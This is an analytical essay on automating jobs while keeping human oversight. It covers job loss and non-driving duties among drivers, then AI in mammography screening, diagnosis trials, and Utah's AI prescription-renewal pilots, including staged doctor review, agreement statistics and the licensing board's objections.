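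The number of jobs lost also matters. The labour federation's estimate of 250,000 and the Teamsters' later figure of 400,000 both come from groups campaigning against automation. The federation also says that over half a million Californians drive for a living, so the larger figure would mean that most of them lose their jobs. Driverless trucks will probably not eliminate that many jobs within a few years, but if they did, 400,000 people would be looking for work at the same time and the assumptions in the table would be far too optimistic.

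Drivers also have good reason to distrust a promise of compensation. A legislature can cut a fund in a bad budget year with less public notice than if it repealed a rule requiring drivers. The state could address this by collecting the levy before it lets a company remove its drivers, and by giving each driver a legal right to the payments. It could also require bargaining first. A 2023 California law, AB 96, requires public transit employers to give unions written notice about automated vehicles that affect their members and then negotiate.

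The arbitration over the firemen suggests a middle course, in which current drivers may keep their jobs until they retire or leave, but employers don't have to replace them. This would cost more than wage insurance in the early years and would not help young people who had hoped to become drivers. Some drivers would still spend their shifts watching trucks drive themselves, unless they had other work to do.

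### Work other than driving

Drivers often have work besides driving. A truck driver checks that the cargo is secure, notices a damaged tyre, and deals with a customer whose loading dock is blocked. A bus driver helps a passenger fasten a wheelchair, calls an ambulance, or tells somebody to stop bothering another passenger. Automating the driving does not automate these tasks, and it might allow the person to do them better.

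A rule based on these duties should name them and require training for them. AB 33 defined its operator by the ability to drive the vehicle and shut it off, which would not have ensured that the operator could help carry a parcel. A bus attendant might do the job well without a driving licence.

The number of workers a duty requires depends on where and how often it arises. Someone at a depot can check a truck's cargo before it leaves, but American rules also require drivers on many trips to check it again within the first 50 miles. A company could have a few workers do this second check at a roadside station instead of keeping one in every cab. On the railways, a conductor at the front of a three-mile train may need an hour to walk to the other end, so a worker in a pickup truck could sometimes reach a faulty car sooner.

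Passengers need help less predictably, and not all of them want it. If one taxi trip in 50 involves somebody who needs help getting in, the company could send an attendant only on those trips. It would have to compare waiting times for passengers who asked for help with everybody else's, because employing too few attendants would save money but make those passengers wait longest. Booking an attendant would not work for a fight on a crowded night bus, because nobody knows in advance that it will happen.

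## Doctors: reading scans, diagnosing and prescribing

A doctor does several jobs, and software may be able to do one before the others. A radiologist reading a mammogram looks for cancer in the same image the software receives. A doctor making a diagnosis has to find out what is wrong, partly by asking the patient questions. A doctor renewing a prescription mostly repeats an earlier decision, and is useful when something has changed since then.

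### Reading scans

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, so software can replace one of them and still leave a person looking at every image. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, software first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read each scan that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

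If a tenth of the scans get two readers and the others get one, the average is 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a saving of 45 percent. The trial saved 44 percent. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet*, including the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years after a clear screening:

| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
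| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI. The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would be missed and appear between screenings. The rate of these cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20 percent or more, and it did. This is good evidence that a programme like Sweden's can drop the second reader for most scans.

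The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. In groups of almost the same size, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the two years after screening. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save some women's lives and give others treatment they never needed. It will take longer to learn how many women are helped and how many are treated unnecessarily.

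The trial can't show what would happen without any radiologist, because at least one looked at every scan. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of the marks and scores, which may have led the radiologists to look more closely in the right places.

An earlier Swedish study comes closer. Dembrower and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system each read scans from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers then worked out which cancers each combination of readers would have found:

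| Who flags scans for discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 261 |

The AI did about as well as two radiologists, but people made the final decision about every scan it flagged. This supports letting software clear scans, but not letting it call women back by itself.

One radiologist working with the AI found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, or one more for every 3,700 scans. If a reading takes a minute, that is about 62 hours of work per extra cancer, plus the time spent discussing the extra false alarms. A hospital with enough radiologists would probably think this worthwhile. One with a long backlog might find more cancers by letting the software clear the lowest-risk scans and spending the time saved on women still waiting.

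To test that properly, researchers would have to let AI clear some scans without a radiologist reading them, then count the cancers that appeared later. Such cancers are rare, at fewer than two per 1,000 women in MASAI, so even a trial of 106,000 women left considerable uncertainty. A programme could start with the lowest-scoring scans and have radiologists read a random sample without seeing the scores. If they saw the scores, they might learn that a low one means there is nothing to find. Reading the sample would also give radiologists some practice at working without the software.

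### Diagnosing from a written case

One trial suggested that doctors were adding little to a language model and perhaps making its results worse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, against 74 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

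The doctors had received no training in how to use the model, and many probably treated it like a search engine, asking narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. Some may also have dismissed its answer when it disagreed with theirs. Later trials changed the instructions or the workflow, with better results:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
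| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 43% | 71% | About 83% |

Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had the doctor and the AI assess each case separately. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on both. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85 percent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent. The difference was not significant.

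That result seems to be only weak evidence against making reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer. The AI was usually right, so being anchored to its answer would usually have helped. An independent first answer should help mainly when the AI is wrong, and there are few such cases in a test where it scores 90 percent.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those with access to GPT-4o scored far higher than those without it. Because both groups had the training, this trial does not show how much the training helped. In the trial described earlier, doctors with such training were still misled by faulty advice.

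In all three trials, the AI alone still had the highest average score. A hospital that wanted only the best answers to written cases would leave the doctor out. But before a case can be written, someone has to question the patient, examine them and decide which facts to record.

### Diagnosing a patient

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people consult language models without a doctor. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems to act out. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants who consulted the same models in their own words named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than participants who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some users left out important symptoms, and others did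 not pick the right suggestion from the model's reply.

A doctor between the patient and the software would have asked about the missing symptoms. This interface role affects the result here more than checking the software's final answer would, but it may not remain a human job. Google's AMIE, a system trained to interview patients, did better than primary-care doctors on most measures in a study with actors playing patients, although everyone had to communicate by text, which doctors rarely do. Today's models are also much better than those Bean and colleagues tested.

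Software can also check the doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. In some visits, a language model read the clinician's notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red light. The clinician had to look at the advice only when the light was red, and could reject it. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool.

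The clinics had to encourage staff to use the software, with coaching and feedback on how often they left red alerts unresolved. OpenAI, which made the model, helped to run the study. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. Still, this arrangement avoids one weakness of human review, because the clinician does the whole job each time and so stays in practice, while the software does the monotonous work of checking for rare mistakes.

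### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has gone further than these trials by planning for prescriptions that no doctor sees first. In January 2026 the state began a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database of dispensed drugs and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4.

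Utah reduces doctors' review of prescription renewals in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. They then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

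Medical Economics and others report that the first 250 renewals are counted separately for each group of drugs. The approved list has at least nine groups, so the total would be at least 2,250 rather than 250. Counting by group would be safer, because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy pills provide very little evidence about blood thinners.

A second pilot lets AI write initial prescriptions. Utah approved Nolla Health's acne service, which starts at $4.99 a month, in October 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI chooses from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each one after it is issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

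Nolla's software has the harder task, because no doctor has already decided that the patient needs the drug. But an acne cream that doesn't work usually does much less harm than the wrong heart drug, so it may be reasonable to loosen oversight of Nolla's software sooner.

In the first stage of either pilot, a doctor must approve a prescription before it goes out, while in the second the doctor reads it afterward. A late review can still help. If a doctor notices the next day that a patient should stop taking a cholesterol drug, the pharmacy can cancel the other 89 days of pills. But a drug that could cause serious bleeding may harm the patient within that day.

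### What 97 percent agreement means

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and its AI completed fewer than 600. The company reports 97 percent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events.

The 97 percent also appears in data that the state published after five months. As Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains, the first doctor to review the AI's proposed renewals agreed with 91 percent. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. The AI "agreed" with doctors in 97 percent of cases because a case counted if either of them approved. For every 1,000 requests that the AI assessed, the results come to roughly this:

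| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Proposed a renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Proposed a renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Referred the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed that it needed referral | 193 |
| Referred the case to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

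The second doctor could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody asked for a second opinion when the first doctor agreed. If a case had counted only when both doctors approved, the rate could have been at most 91 percent. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Doc in a Box* (2026), called the results "very reasonable" and quoted only the higher figure for renewals, though it explained how the state had counted.

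The second doctors objected to about a third of the cases they saw, whereas first doctors had objected to 9 percent of all proposed renewals. The first doctors' objections were probably not just the random differences of opinion that are normal among doctors. Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both doctors disagreed with the AI. Those patients would presumably have received the prescriptions if doctors had not checked them first.

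The second doctors judged only about one in three of the first doctors' objections to be justified. By the earlier rule, such review reduces accuracy if every mistake counts equally. But asking for a blood test that turns out to be unnecessary is usually a much smaller mistake than renewing a drug that has begun to damage someone's kidneys. If the second mistake is more than twice as bad, the review is worth having.

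The doctors and the AI can also agree and both be wrong, because the doctors judged the renewals from the information that the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a database of dispensed drugs may leave out, including kidney tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses, and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 renewals are unsafe because of a test result that neither the AI nor the doctor has. They could agree on all 1,000 and be wrong about 20. A group of researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic points out that rules for escalating cases can't take account of data the system doesn't have.

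The reviewers in those first five months were also Doctronic's own doctors. In a better test, independent doctors would see the patient's full records, but not the AI's answer, and say what they would do. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. Their findings will be more useful if they can see facts that the AI missed.

### What an absence of harm can show

The company's report of no adverse events is good news, but with so few renewals it can't rule out a fairly high rate of harm. If each renewal has a chance r of harming the patient, the chance of seeing no harm in n renewals is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 percent gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. It comes to about 3 / n:

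| Cases without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 0.5 percent of renewals caused harm, 100,000 renewals would harm 500 people. The true rate may be far lower, and a doctor's record of 600 renewals without incident wouldn't rule out a 0.5 percent rate either. But doctors also have years of training and can lose their licences, so nobody relies on the 600 renewals alone.

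The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. A patient who develops kidney trouble five months later may not connect it with a renewal, or may tell a hospital that never tells Doctronic. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare, so doctors had been checking every renewal until then. The clean record therefore mostly reflects the work of the AI and the doctors together, and is weak evidence about what the AI would do without them.

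The results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors had found some of its referrals too cautious. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If the company makes the software less cautious, doctors should resume checking the kinds of cases it has begun to approve. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello, whom TechTarget also quotes, warns that a company may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption with much less scrutiny than the tool first received.

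### The demand to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, eight doctors and three physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". It also objected to learning of the agreement only after the service was live. It wrote that the state had allowed "AI or other financial motivations" to override patient safety.

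The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They denied any interest in the company's finances and invited the board to examine the data. They added that the board's role was advisory and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

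The state's main answer is a good reason not to stop the first stage. While a doctor approves every renewal, patients probably face little more risk than they would from an ordinary online clinic. But the answer doesn't justify beginning the second stage, which was the board's main concern, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

Members of the medical and pharmacy boards also named specific drugs on the list that seemed too risky. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal, and having people on several other drugs see a doctor at set intervals. These changes suggest that the medical concerns had merit and that the state should have consulted the board earlier. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state and the board have since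 set up a joint working group.

To address the missing records, the office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or see the patient by video. In its memo, it recommended that the company only encourage this and ask patients who declined why. It was concerned that a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, whom the pilot might help most.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal-medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, which is right for the reasons above. It also asked whether the software misses important problems, and whether it misses them more often for some groups of patients.

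The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) had already backed the suspension and asked for oversight that is "substantive, not symbolic", with records of when doctors reject the AI's answers. A count of rejections wouldn't be enough, as the earlier example of the imaginary reviewers shows, but the records would at least let somebody check whether the rejections were justified.

### Interests on every side

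Doctors have a professional interest in this dispute. The law reserves most prescribing for licensed people, and doctors could lose income if patients renew a drug for $4 instead of paying for an appointment. But renewals also take up a lot of time that doctors would rather spend with patients, so some may welcome automation. Doctronic's proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how doctors could save two hours a day by renewing prescriptions once a year.

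Doctronic hopes to add more drugs and expand to other states. Utah's government says it has no financial stake, but it has a reputation to protect. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the state as a national leader. None of this shows that anybody is arguing in bad faith, and guessing at motives is less useful than asking what evidence would change each side's mind.

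The College of Physicians would accept autonomous prescription renewals only after independent evidence, but it also requires "appropriate physician oversight" and says AI should "complement, not supplant" doctors' judgment. If that means a doctor must look at every renewal, the College must have some reason besides accuracy. The most likely reason is accountability, since the College asks in its letter who would be responsible when a patient is harmed. That concern is reasonable, but a company with enough insurance could perhaps address it without a doctor reading each request.

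The state should also say how well the AI must perform before a doctor stops checking its work. The state's agreement with Doctronic lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure the AI must reach. Without one, the company can't know what it has to prove, and critics can't tell whether the state lowered its standards.

Utah has improved its terms on accountability. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the first clause and no longer applying the cap to renewals. The office's later *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes. Utah's draft law would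 extend this approach.

### Access, cost and what patients want

The strongest argument for the pilot is that many people have no doctor to ask. The state's memo cites an estimate that 22 percent of adults in Utah lack a regular primary-care provider. A patient whose blood-pressure pills run out on Friday may be worse off waiting three weeks for a careful doctor than getting a quick renewal from software that is sometimes wrong.

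The fair comparison is therefore with the care patients would otherwise get. The memo notes that busy clinics often renew prescriptions from a queue without much individual review, and that Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. It also notes that these comparisons are limited, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing test results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

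Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. If so, much of a renewal's value comes from the conversation it prompts, which an approval rate doesn't measure. But a doctor who signs 40 renewals at the end of the day without speaking to any of the patients adds little that software couldn't.

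Supporters often say that about 125,000 people in the United States die each year because they fail to take their medicine. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though it had heard praise for the service's long hours and its help in several languages. To measure the benefit, the state could offer the service to a random half of eligible patients and compare how many days each half went without their medicine.

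Besides the $4 fee, a renewal without a visit can also affect later medical costs. The insurer and the patient pay far more than they saved if it leads to a hospital stay that a blood test would have prevented, but they save far more than the price of a visit if it prevents a stroke by keeping the patient on their pills. Nobody knows yet which happens more often.

Pavelle says repeat use of Doctronic is "off the charts". That shows that people who chose the service like it, but we can learn little from it about people who would never try it. Doctronic's patients can ask for a doctor at any point, which seems better than making everyone use software or making everyone wait for a doctor. But they can only make a real choice if they know that the software may not have seen their latest test results.

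### Removing the doctor in stages

It is sensible to start with full review and loosen it later, because nobody knows how risky a new system is and the doctors' objections show where it fails. But the number of patients is a poor basis for deciding when to loosen it. Harmless drugs may not need 250 advance reviews, and drugs that can kill need more. A better rule would set a limit on serious errors for each group of drugs and require a doctor's review until there were enough cases to show that the AI stayed below that limit.

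The last stage needs the most care because random checks find common errors much more easily than rare ones. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 50 of them. If 2 percent of the renewals are unsafe, there is a 36 percent chance that the sample contains none of them. If one in 500 is unsafe, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Doctors could check more prescriptions for risky drugs and fewer for safe ones, much as the riskiest scans in the Swedish trial got two readers. As with any selective review, they should still check a few of the cases that seem safe.

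The state should also decide in advance what would make it require doctors to review every renewal again, such as one serious injury, a new version of the software, or a rise in the number of renewals that pharmacists question. Doctronic would need to keep enough doctors available to resume full review at short notice. At 3,000 renewals a month and five minutes each, that would take 250 hours a month, or nearly two doctors working full time. If the company has let those doctors go, the state will have to choose between stopping the service and letting it run unchecked.
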